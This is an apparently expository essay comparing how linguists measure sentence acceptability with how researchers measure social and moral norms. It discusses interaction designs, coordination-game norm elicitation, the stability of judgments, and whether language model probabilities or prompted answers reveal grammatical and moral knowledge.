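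Some behaviours are more appropriate than others almost everywhere, and some situations restrict almost all behaviour, a property Price and Bouffard called situational constraint. Particular combinations of behaviour and situation also accounted for a substantial share of the variation, so one can't fully predict a judgment by adding the effect of the behaviour to the effect of the situation. In a related study, Price's *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, the behaviours and the situations each fell into four clusters, and certain clusters of behaviour were appropriate only in certain clusters of situations.

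Statisticians call such a combined effect an interaction. The smallest design that can measure one has two factors with two levels each, and linguists use it often.

### Two worked examples

Most English speakers accept "What did you claim that John bought?" but not "What did you make the claim that John bought?" It is hard to form a question about something inside the noun phrase "the claim that John bought …". The second question seems to improve if it begins with "Which book" in place of "What". Schütze and Sprouse use this case to show why a researcher needs all four sentences. The following ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented:

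| | "What did you …" | "Which book did you …" |
|---|---|---|
| "… claim that John bought?" | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| "… make the claim that John bought?" | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that "which book" repairs the bad question by 1.4 points. But it might improve every question, and the top row shows that it adds 0.2 even where nothing needs repair. The interaction is the difference between the two improvements:

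(3.9 − 2.5) − (6.2 − 6.0) = 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2

These 1.2 points are how much "which book" specifically helps a question about something inside the noun phrase, after removing the general appeal of "which book" and the general badness of the bottom row. Part of this interaction could come from the scale, because the sentences in the top row are already rated close to 7 and have little room to improve.

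The same design improves on the comparison between laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral by adding a second behaviour in both places. These ratings, from 0 to 9, are also invented:

| | At a party | At a funeral |
|---|---|---|
| Laughing | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Talking | 8.2 | 4.6 |

(8.4 − 1.6) − (8.2 − 4.6) = 6.8 − 3.6 = 3.2

Laughter is rated 6.8 points lower at the funeral than at the party. Talking is also rated lower, by 3.6 points, because funerals restrict most behavior. The 3.2-point difference measures how much more the funeral lowers the rating for laughter than for talking. Without the ratings for talking, a researcher might conclude that a person or model knows something about laughter at funerals when they know only that funerals are strict.

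The interaction leaves open which feature of a funeral makes laughter so unwelcome. It could be the family's grief, the silence or the presence of a priest. To find out, a researcher can write vignettes, short stories that differ in a single fact. In one version a guest laughs at a joke in the eulogy, and in the other the guest laughs at the same moment but there is no joke.

### Paying people to match each other

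A person who rates a behaviour may describe the norm or express a private opinion. To encourage people to describe the norm, the economists Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), paid them extra if their rating of a randomly chosen action was the most common one in the session.

The actions came from the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing, and the decider may give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the decider may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same eleven final divisions, so they are close to a minimal pair.

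Each of 199 participants read about one version and rated every possible choice, from very socially inappropriate (scored −1) through −1/3 and 1/3 to very socially appropriate (scored 1). Among the averages were these:

| Decider and stranger end with | Standard version | Bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $8 and $2 | gives $2: −0.44 | takes $3: −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | gives $4: 0.14 | takes $1: −0.09 |
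| $5 and $5 | gives $5: 0.87 | leaves things as they are: 0.93 |

On balance, people judged keeping $6 appropriate after giving $4 away but inappropriate after taking $1. The norm therefore concerns the act as well as the outcome.

The payment works because no rating in itself earns more than another, so participants need some clue to what the others will choose. The most obvious clue is their shared sense of what is appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral midpoint in case participants converged on it for convenience.

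They then used the ratings to predict what other people would do with real money. In their model, the value of an action *a* to the decider is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the decider ends up with, V is how much the decider values it, N(a) is the average rating of the action, and γ is how much the decider cares about norms. Because taking even $1 looks bad in the bully version, the model predicts that more people will split the money equally and that the rest will more often take everything. Krupka and Weber report that changes in norms explained almost all the differences in behaviour across their own and several earlier experiments. People behaved as if acting appropriately rather than inappropriately was worth about $5 to them.

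An average can still hide disagreement. In the standard version, 43% of participants rated giving away the whole $10 as very appropriate and 26% rated it as very inappropriate. The average rating was 0.18, which suggests mild approval, but few participants may have felt that way.

Researchers have since combined this method with vignettes. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate ways of dividing £10. Half read that a person chose the division, and half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants rated the model's offers as less appropriate, although the most common ratings did not change. Because the second version introduces both a model and delegation, a third version in which the person delegated the choice to another human would help show whether people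 object to the model or to the delegation.

### How consistent the judgments are

Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, had people judge sentences from the *Linguistic Inquiry* sample twice in one sitting, with a picture puzzle in between. They also gave the sentences to a new group. For each of 150 sentence pairs, they checked whether the statistics supported the same conclusion both times. With a rating scale, the conclusion changed for 11 pairs when the same people answered again and for 17 when new people did. With magnitude estimation, the figures were 18 and 28, but they fell to 15 and 21 after the researchers corrected for differences in how individuals used the scale. Whenever the conclusion changed with either method, the difference between the two sentences was significant on one occasion and not on the other, and it never reversed.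 Forced choice produced some reversals, but only in smaller samples.

Moral judgments seem less steady, at least in individuals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people twice, six to eight days apart, whether someone should act in dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% changed enough that a participant who took a position on one occasion did not take it on the other. The paper also describes an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues that found the same correlation between people's average answers to five dilemmas at least eight days apart.

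These figures should not be compared directly with those for sentences. Langsford and colleagues retested people within the hour and compared conclusions from whole groups, in which individual changes largely cancel out. Dilemmas are also meant to be hard, and people might change their judgments of sentences just as often if a linguist used only ones like the sentence about the cat and the dog. But difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable as judgments of dilemmas.

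Group averages are stable for both grammatical acceptability and social norms. When Lau and colleagues had different raters judge the same sentences in a second experiment, the averages correlated with the earlier ones at 0.93 or more. Krupka and Weber found almost no difference between the ratings they collected in Pittsburgh and in Michigan, years apart. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) found much the same norms whether people took the role of the decider, the recipient or an outsider.

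Individuals agree less closely. Strimling and colleagues report a typical standard error of 0.32 for a cell with about 40 ratings. Multiplying by the square root of 40 gives a standard deviation of about 2, so two Americans can easily differ by two or three points out of 9 when rating the same behaviour. Language experts also disagree. Lau and colleagues asked five linguistically trained speakers which textbook sentences were odd in meaning rather than in grammar. Their agreement was 0.30 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

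Order and repetition can distort both kinds of judgment. Sprouse and colleagues showed each forced-choice pair to half of the participants in one order and to the rest in reverse, and never showed anyone the same construction twice. Experience with the task may also matter. Schütze and Sprouse cite a study in which people who had taken part in a sentence experiment before gave different ratings from newcomers. For dilemmas, Hauser and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing only each person's first answer.

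That solution has a drawback, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. When an irrelevant change to a case alters the verdict, which is called a framing effect, comparing separate groups doesn't show how many people would change their minds. Suppose that 60% of one group approve of an act under one wording and 50% of another group approve under a second wording (again, invented figures). If people saw both wordings, as few as 10% might change their minds, but it could be as many as 90%, if 50% switched from approval to disapproval and 40% switched the other way. Researchers can only find out by giving both wordings to the same people, who may then remember their first answer and try to be consistent.

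### One's own view or the group's

Someone who says that a sentence sounds wrong is reporting a personal reaction, but linguists treat it as evidence about a language that many people share. The reaction seldom conflicts with how the shared language works. Schütze and Sprouse list three interpretations that linguists have offered when a quarter of participants accept a sentence that the rest reject: the minority are answering carelessly, they speak a different dialect, or the supposed rule does not exist. A fourth interpretation, that the minority know how everyone speaks, including themselves, and disapprove of it, would be strange.

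When people judge conduct, their own opinions often differ from what they believe others think. In an office, for example, seven people in ten might see nothing wrong with leaving at five, while nine in ten believe their colleagues would disapprove. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A survey of private opinions would find that leaving at five is appropriate, whereas Krupka and Weber's method would find it inappropriate and would probably better predict when people go home. Both results are valid because the survey measures what people think and Krupka and Weber's method measures what they believe others think.

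Strimling and colleagues argue that ratings of appropriateness mostly reflect a perceived norm rather than a personal preference. They need this assumption because they compare people's own ratings with a model's estimates of the average rating. The assumption is plausible for belching in a lift, where few people have a view of their own, but less plausible for kissing at the cinema, and it fails for many moral questions. Someone who says that eating meat is wrong is stating their own view, and may know that most people disagree.

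Krupka and Weber's instructions blur the distinction between what is moral and what is socially accepted, since they define appropriate actions partly as "consistent with moral or proper social behavior". This hardly matters when the question is how to divide $10. But an abolitionist in a slaveholding town, paid to match the neighbours' ratings, would have had to rate slavery as appropriate. If researchers used those ratings as the correct answers in a test, they would mark a model wrong for giving the abolitionist's real opinion.

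## Evidence from the probabilities models assign to text

Linguists have to ask people to judge a sentence, but with a language model they can instead read the probability it assigns to the sentence. This works well for grammar if researchers first correct for the other things that affect the probability. On stories about right and wrong, the same measurement gave results close to chance, although models that could answer questions usually chose the right action when asked.

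### Why probability is not grammaticality

The probability of a sentence is the chance that a randomly picked sentence will be that one. The sentence about hunting that people rated 3.69 out of 4 appears once in the British National Corpus, among almost 5 million sentences. Lau and colleagues would be very surprised to find it again in a second corpus of that size, so its probability must be far below one in 5 million. Most long sentences are about as rare, whether or not they are well formed.

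No fixed probability cutoff can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a linguist counted a sentence as grammatical if its probability was above 0.01. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences could pass. A cutoff of one in a billion would admit fewer than a billion. But English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since a speaker can always join two of them with "and".

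Rare words also make a sentence less probable without making it much less acceptable. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the first is much more probable because people mention cats more often than yaks. A short, clumsy sentence made of common words can easily be more probable than a long, elegant one that contains rare words.

Probability and acceptability are still related, because people mostly produce acceptable sentences. Other things being equal, an acceptable sentence is more probable than an unacceptable one. Researchers have tried to control for other differences either by correcting the probability for length and word frequency or by comparing two sentences that differ only in grammar.

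### Correcting for length and rare words

The best-known correction is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR(S) = (log Pₘ(S) − log Pᵤ(S)) ÷ |S|

Here Pₘ(S) is the probability the model assigns to sentence S, and |S| is the number of words in S. Pᵤ(S) is the probability S would have if each word occurred at its overall frequency in the language, regardless of the words before it. Subtracting log Pᵤ(S) corrects for rare words, and dividing by |S| corrects for length.

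Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much, on average, the preceding words raise the probability of each word in a sentence. Suppose that "cat" makes up one word in 10,000 of ordinary text and "yak" one in a million, and that after "I saw a", a model gives "cat" a probability of 1 in 500 and "yak" 1 in 50,000 (all of these figures are invented). "I saw a cat" is then 100 times as probable as "I saw a yak", but the two sentences have the same SLOR because "I saw a" makes each noun 20 times as likely as it is in general.

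Lau and colleagues tested the correction on the sentences they had put through machine translation. They trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words each and compared the models' scores with people's average ratings. For sentences from the British National Corpus, SLOR raised the correlation between their neural network's scores and the ratings from 0.32, using raw log probabilities, to 0.53. For German sentences from Wikipedia, it raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.69. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at about 0.7 in English and a little under 0.8 in German, so the German result was not far below an individual's. Scores based on only the few least probable words in each sentence did about as well as SLOR, so a sentence may sound bad mainly because of problems in one or two places.

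On 133 examples from a syntax textbook, however, SLOR lowered the same network's correlation from 0.32 to 0.23, and no combination of model and score came near the human figure. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) also reports that SLOR performed poorly with a different set of models. Lappin describes later work with BERT and XLNet, two models that use the words on both sides of a gap. The best score in that work corrected only for length and reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.74. The right correction seems to depend on the model and the sentences, so it is hard to justify choosing one in advance.

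### Why the message cancels in a minimal pair

The minimal pair avoids the need for a correction, and Hu and colleagues have worked out why. They treat a sentence as the result of two things: a message that somebody wants to convey, and whether that person words it correctly. The probability of a string s is a sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

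The sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer words the message correctly and 0 if the writer makes an error. P(m) is the probability that somebody wants to convey m.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording and that writers make errors with a small probability, ε. Take a correct sentence, such as "The cats annoy Tim". Only one message has this as its correct wording. Someone might produce the same words by bungling another message, but that is rare enough to ignore. So

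P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

No message has "The cats annoys Tim" as its correct wording, so this string can only come from an error. The likeliest source is a writer who had the same message in mind and slipped once. If there are K different slips to make, the chance of making this particular one and then no other is (1 − ε)/K. So

P(faulty) ≈ ε × (1 − ε)/K × P(m)

Dividing the first line by the second removes both P(m) and (1 − ε):

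P(correct) ÷ P(faulty) ≈ K/ε

Suppose writers produce one faulty sentence for every 100 correct ones, and that ten errors are possible and equally likely. The correct version of a sentence is then 10 ÷ 0.01, or 1,000, times as probable as a version with any particular error. If one sentence in a billion conveys the message, the correct version has a probability of about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the faulty one about 9.9 × 10⁻¹³. If the message is a thousand times rarer, both probabilities fall by the same factor and the ratio does not change, so a pair of sentences about a rare topic, such as yaks, is as good a test as a pair about a common one, such as cats.

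When the messages differ, they no longer cancel, and the ratio becomes

P(correct) ÷ P(faulty) ≈ (K/ε) × P(m₁)/P(m₂)

With the same illustrative figures, a faulty sentence will be more probable than the correct one if its message is over 1,000 times as common. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia. A model that assigns the second sentence a higher probability may therefore still have learned how "herself" works.

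The derivation also assumes that error rates vary much less from message to message than the messages' frequencies do. This is much safer than assuming that every message has about the same error rate, because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a writer is more likely than usual to garble a sentence like the one about the cat, the dog and the man.

### Testing the formula

Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. The base models they used ranged from GPT-2, whose English version has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion.

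According to the formula, the probability of a faulty sentence should rise and fall with that of its correct partner, because the two share a message. If probability depended on grammar alone, all faulty sentences would instead have similar, very low probabilities. The log probabilities were strongly correlated within pairs in both languages, and the correlation was weaker when the two sentences were further apart in meaning.

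The formula also implies that the gap in log probability within a pair should match the gap in people's ratings. Hu and colleagues confirmed this with the contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry* and with examples from a Chinese syntax textbook. In English, the match was again weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. The Chinese set, which had only 213 pairs, showed no such clear trend.

Hu and colleagues' last prediction was that scores based on probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once the pairs were broken up and all the sentences mixed together, because differences in message should outweigh differences in grammar. They measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, where 50% is guessing. They tried five scores, including raw probability and SLOR, and none did better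 than 75% on this measure. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time.

Evelina Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, regard the need for pairs as a weakness in the models themselves. People can judge a sentence on its own, so a system that can tell good sentences from bad only by comparing them differs from people in an important way. Hu and colleagues answer that the overlap is what one should expect from a system that has learned both grammar and what people talk about, and that a test has to suit the system it tests.

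The answer succeeds as a defence of the method. Poor separation is not evidence for or against a model's knowledge of grammar, so that evidence has to come from the pairs. Hu and colleagues also admit it is puzzling that models almost never write ungrammatical sentences, yet the probabilities they assign to grammatical and ungrammatical ones overlap a great deal. Producing grammatical sentences may be easier than telling them from ungrammatical ones.

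### Minimal pairs on a large scale

The standard collection of pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar. Some pairs concern agreement, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Others are subtler, such as "No boy knew fewer than six guys" and "No boy knew at most six guys". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

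To check the answers, 20 people judged each of five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judgments agreed 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model at the time, scored 81.5%. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous four scored 61.2%.

GPT-2's performance was uneven. It scored 99.6% on pairs like the one about the girls, slightly above individual people. On subject-verb agreement it scored 89.0%, compared with 90.9% for people, and on quantifiers, such as "fewer than" and "at most", it scored 71.3%, compared with 86.6% for people.

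Templates make it easy to produce many pairs, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that the resulting sentences vary little in structure and often make little sense. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes yields sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". They note that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, and on Hu and colleagues' account the strangeness of the message cancels out when the two are compared. The lack of variety is a more serious objection, because sentences from the same template are not independent tests. Pairing also does not remove every difficulty with length and word frequency. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which presents a Romanian benchmark, notes that correcting for them can change the results.

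Newer models do better, though not in every language. *BLiMPPI* (2026) compares scores on MultiBLiMP, a multilingual benchmark, with scores on pairs about polarity items, which are words like "ever" that need a negative or similar context. In each of seven languages, including Icelandic, Urdu and Dutch, Gemma 27B scored at least 95.7% on MultiBLiMP and at least 93.6% on the polarity pairs. OLMo 32B, a slightly larger model, scored 90.8% on MultiBLiMP and 68.7% on the polarity pairs in Dutch, and 86.9% and 45.2% in Armenian.

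### Matching people by degrees

A benchmark that scores answers only as right or wrong cannot show whether models reproduce the gradations in people's ratings. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied a construction where these gradations are well known. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw", but most find something wrong with "I know what she hates art and loves". In each sentence, the listener must connect "what" to a gap after the last verb. Linguists call a phrase that blocks this connection an island, and verb phrases joined by "and" block it to varying degrees.

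Boguraev and Mahowald did not use the probability of the whole sentence. They used surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is high when the word is unexpected. They measured it for two ways of continuing each sentence, once after "what" and once after "that". These surprisals are invented:

| Sentence so far | Next comes "the" | Next comes a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 8 | 2 |
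| I know that she looked down and saw | 2 | 7 |
| I know what she drank whiskey and played | 7 | 7 |
| I know that she drank whiskey and played | 2 | 7 |

If a model has connected "what" to the gap, it should expect the sentence to stop there and should be surprised by "the". After "that", it should expect the reverse. The score is the interaction between the two:

(8 − 2) − (2 − 7) = 11 for "looked down and saw"

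(7 − 2) − (7 − 7) = 5 for "drank whiskey and played"

Linguists use the same two-by-two design with human ratings. It controls for how probable the verbs and each continuation are in general, which isolates the effect of "what".

Boguraev and Mahowald calculated this score for 33 sentence templates in 25 models, from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They compared the scores with ratings that other researchers had collected from 442 people, about 20 per phrase. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so even quite small models had learned roughly how bad each phrase is, as well as which ones are bad. Linguists have often cited islands as the best case for the poverty of the stimulus argument, but the models learned them without an innate grammar. They did, however, learn from far more text than a child hears.

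### Measuring compared with asking

For a while, researchers who tested a model's grammar by asking it questions were likely to underestimate its ability. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this method with measuring probabilities directly. They tested six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. For the direct test, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the prompted tests, they either asked about each sentence separately, for example whether it was a good sentence of English, or showed both and asked which was better. They tried three wordings of each request.

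Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Prompted answers improved when the models saw both sentences together, at least for models that did better than chance. The answers agreed less with the probabilities the further the task was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded only that a model's failure when asked does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Levy suggested that a model's probabilities might correspond to competence and its answers to performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that models have no such distinction, because a model that gets a sentence wrong will not do better with more time, whereas a tired person might. Hu and Levy replied that models often do correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or lets them reason first. Later work supports them. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found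 that large models could explain a grammatical rule and still fail to apply it. People, by contrast, usually apply rules they cannot explain. When the researchers put the models' explanations into the prompt and had small models reason step by step, the average gap in accuracy between small and large models fell from 13.0 to 5.8 percentage points.

The models Hu and Levy tested are now old, and asking models for their judgments has become more reliable. In the experiment with pictures that Lappin reviews, InternVL3-8B's prompted ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings, compared with 0.72 for its corrected log probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 0.84 and 0.79. But prompted answers have their own distortions. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders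 and reports how often the answer stays the same.

Neither method is always better for testing grammatical knowledge, but both detect a good deal of it.

### Stories about right and wrong

In *HISTOIRESMORALES*, Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues (2025) used 12,000 short stories about conduct from an English collection called Moral Stories, together with a French version that they produced with GPT-3.5 and adapted to life in France. Each story states a norm, a situation and the main character's goal, then offers a moral and an immoral action. In one, the norm is that it is hurtful not to answer a parent's phone calls. Todd is out with friends and wants to go to a bar when his parents ring. He either answers and promises to call back later, or ignores the call. He goes to the bar in both versions.

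The labels seem sound, at least for France. Four French annotators checked 500 of the norms and their actions. More than two disagreed with the label for only 1% of moral actions and 4.2% of immoral ones.

Leteno and colleagues joined the norm, situation and intention to each action in turn and measured the perplexity of the two texts. They counted how often the version with the moral action had the lower perplexity. They also described the two actions to the models and asked, "Which option would you choose in this scenario?", sometimes leaving out the norm. All the models in this table had instruction tuning, and the figures are the percentage of stories in which the moral action came out ahead:

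| Model and language | By perplexity | When asked, with the norm | When asked, without the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, English | 46.3 | 93.8 | 91.7 |
| Mistral-7B, French | 49.3 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| CroissantLLM, English | 49.3 | – | – |
| CroissantLLM, French | 50.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | – | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, French | – | 97.2 | 96.0 |

Only Mistral has results from both tests. CroissantLLM, a bilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, continued the text instead of choosing, and Leteno and colleagues did not report perplexities for Llama. The prompted results exclude the stories on which Llama refused to answer, which averaged between 29 and 226 per run, depending on the language and on whether the prompt included the norm. That is too few out of 12,000 to matter much.

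Mistral's lower score in French comes from the roughly 10% of stories in which it chose the moral action in English and the immoral one in French. Many of these were unclear cases. In one, a father who wants to protect his children puts up either cameras around the yard, which counts as moral, or an electric fence, which counts as immoral. Leteno and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Mistral having been trained on less French.

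When asked in English, Mistral chose the moral action in more than nine out of ten stories. But it assigned lower perplexity to the moral action in fewer than half of the same stories.

### What the probability of a story measures

Another of Hu and Levy's tests suggests an explanation. It compared the probabilities models assigned to "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Both sentences are grammatical and differ only in their message. The models assigned a higher probability to the first because archers in texts release arrows. When two sentences differ only in message, their probabilities reflect what people write about.

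"He returned the wallet" and "he kept the wallet" are a pair of this kind. Hu and colleagues apply their formula only to grammar, so using it for conduct is an inference, but it takes only one step. Each sentence is the correct wording of its message, so each has a probability of about (1 − ε) × P(m), and

P("he returned the wallet") ÷ P("he kept the wallet") ≈ P(returned) ÷ P(kept)

The two sentences in the grammatical pair had the same message, so the difference in their probabilities came from the error. The sentences in this pair are equally grammatical, and the difference comes from how probable their messages are. Leteno and colleagues suggest something close to this when they say that the two versions may have similar perplexities because both are fluent.

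How often people convey a message depends on what happens and on what they find worth telling. Suppose that of every 100 people who find a wallet, 90 return it and 10 keep it. If people write about one return in 100 but one theft in ten, thefts will appear in print slightly more often than returns. Yet most people returned the wallet, and nearly all of them would say that was right. Disapproval makes an act rarer but more worth telling, so a model that had learned exactly how often each sentence occurs would have learned little from those frequencies about which act is wrong.

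Text is an instance of language use, but it only describes most other conduct. Someone who writes "He kept the wallet" is following the rules of English but is not keeping a wallet. As *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out, a string's probability by definition reflects how likely the model is to generate that string. The probability of "He kept the wallet" therefore measures how likely the model is to write the sentence, not how likely it is to keep a wallet.

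There are exceptions, since people thank, insult, apologise and make promises in writing. A model's probabilities for a polite and a rude reply to a letter of condolence should provide some evidence about manners, because writing the reply is itself good or bad behaviour. But the probabilities would reflect what people do rather than what they approve of, and on some websites the rude reply might be more probable.

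A better design could remove part of the problem. A researcher could measure the probability of "laughed" and "talked" after an opening set at a funeral and after one set at a party, then calculate the interaction as Boguraev and Mahowald did. This would control for how often people write about laughter in general and how freely they write about funerals, but not for how often they write about laughter at funerals, which depends on both what mourners do and what people find worth telling. The problem can be removed completely for grammar because a writer can express the same message grammatically or ungrammatically. The conduct that people judge is part of the message, so two descriptions can't differ in conduct without also differing in message.

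### Other explanations

The models' small size probably does not explain their poor results by perplexity. The version of GPT-2 that scored 81.5% on BLiMP had only about a ninth of Mistral's parameters, so a model does not need to be large for its probabilities to reveal what it knows about grammar. Morality could be harder to learn than grammar, but Mistral did well on the same stories when asked about them, and by perplexity it was no better than the much smaller CroissantLLM.

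Mistral's answers may exaggerate what it had learned from text. It was asked what it would choose, and instruction tuning tends to teach models to give respectable answers to such questions. This could explain some of the gap between the two methods, but not why the perplexity results were near 50%. The base versions of Mistral and CroissantLLM, which had no such tuning, gave similar results, between 44% and 51%. Ordinary instruction tuning apparently changed the stories' probabilities little, although Leteno and colleagues could shift them with further training designed to do so.

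More troublingly, the stories' stated intentions might affect the perplexities. In one story, Amy sees her father's wallet and "wants to consider taking money" from it. A reader guessing the next sentence might well expect her to take the money. The opening norm could have the same effect, since a storyteller who announces a rule often has somebody break it. Other intentions are harmless, like Todd's wish to go to a bar. Nobody seems to have measured the perplexities with the norm and the intention removed.

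If these openings do lower the figures, that fits the account above, because the probabilities would be following the plot. But the 46% figure would then partly reflect how these stories were written, and stories with blander openings might score somewhat higher. Mistral's answers did not follow the plot in the same way, since the model still mostly chose the moral action when the prompts also included the intention.

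Length explains little of the result. The moral actions average 17.3 tokens in English and the immoral ones 17.5. Leteno and colleagues also scored the actions by likelihood, with and without a correction for length, and the correction never changed a result by more than about one percentage point. The choice of score mattered somewhat. By likelihood, the moral action scored higher in 49% to 58% of stories, with the highest share for CroissantLLM in French. There may therefore be a slight preference for the moral action in some conditions, but it is much weaker than the preference for grammatical sentences.

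The average perplexities also look closer than they should because the moral and immoral versions share most of their text. The norm, situation and intention are the same in both and make up more than two-thirds of each text, so the averages could hardly have been far apart. Mistral's averages in English were 3.42 for the moral versions and 3.34 for the immoral ones. The shared text does not affect the count of how often each version had the lower perplexity.

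The main gap in the evidence is that Mistral is the only model with results from both methods, and it has just 7 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have replicated the results on larger models, although anyone with enough computing power could run the stories through an open model such as Llama-3-70B. Doing so would help decide between the explanations. If small models have merely learned too little, larger models should more often give the moral action the higher probability. If the probabilities reflect what people write about, a larger model will estimate that more accurately, and there is no reason to expect its score to rise toward the 80% or 90% that models reach on grammar.

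## Asking models for ratings

Many companies do not release the probabilities that their largest models assign to text, so researchers have to ask these models for judgments in words. Early attempts with sentences led to a dispute over whether language models could recognise bad grammar at all. Newer models recognise it about as well as people do. They also predict how Americans will rate everyday behaviour. By one measure they do this better than almost any single American, although part of that advantage comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

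### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The 80 sentences covered eight points of grammar, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Some tested agreement, like the sentence about the key to the cabinets, and others had nested clauses, like the one about the cat, the dog and the man. The researchers asked about every sentence ten times. Eighty people answered the same question, ten for each point of grammar.

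The models answered 57% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, although only half of the sentences were grammatical. A model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers together determine how often it accepted each kind of sentence, so the last two columns of this table follow from the first two:

| Model | Answered "yes" | Correct | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences accepted |
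|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

davinci3 accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences, but it accepted most of the others too. Agreement was the only point of grammar on which the models rejected bad sentences more often than chance. People did well with both kinds of sentence.

The models also changed their answers about one time in five when a sentence was repeated. People changed their answers to the ungrammatical sentences less often than the models did and, unlike the models, became more accurate with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models could not identify the limits of English grammar, and that there was no good reason to treat them as theories of human language.

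Some of the inconsistency comes from the way chatbots produce text. They normally pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Dentella and colleagues left it at its default. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. Two answers in a row will then differ with a probability of

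2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

even though nothing about the model has changed. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, note that a model's consistency depends largely on this setting, and they set it to zero, which makes the program choose the most probable word. But randomness does not explain the errors. When Dentella and colleagues counted only the answer that each model gave most often to each sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose to 85%.

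Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote a second version of each of the 80 sentences, changing only the relevant point of grammar, and compared the probabilities GPT-3 models assigned to the two versions. The grammatical version almost always had the higher probability. The exception was nested clauses, which people had judged correctly only 47.1% of the time. The difference in probability within a pair also predicted how many people had accepted the sentence, with correlations of about 0.7.

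Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. Dentella and colleagues had marked sentences in which a foreman "saved themselves" as ungrammatical. Some participants rejected all such sentences and others accepted them all, which looks more like a difference in how people speak than carelessness. Similarly, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as wrong.

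Finally, the people and the models had done slightly different tasks. People pressed C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one, whereas the models could reply in any words. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the C and N instruction, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both versions of GPT-3 still performed near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people, even when scored against the disputed labels.

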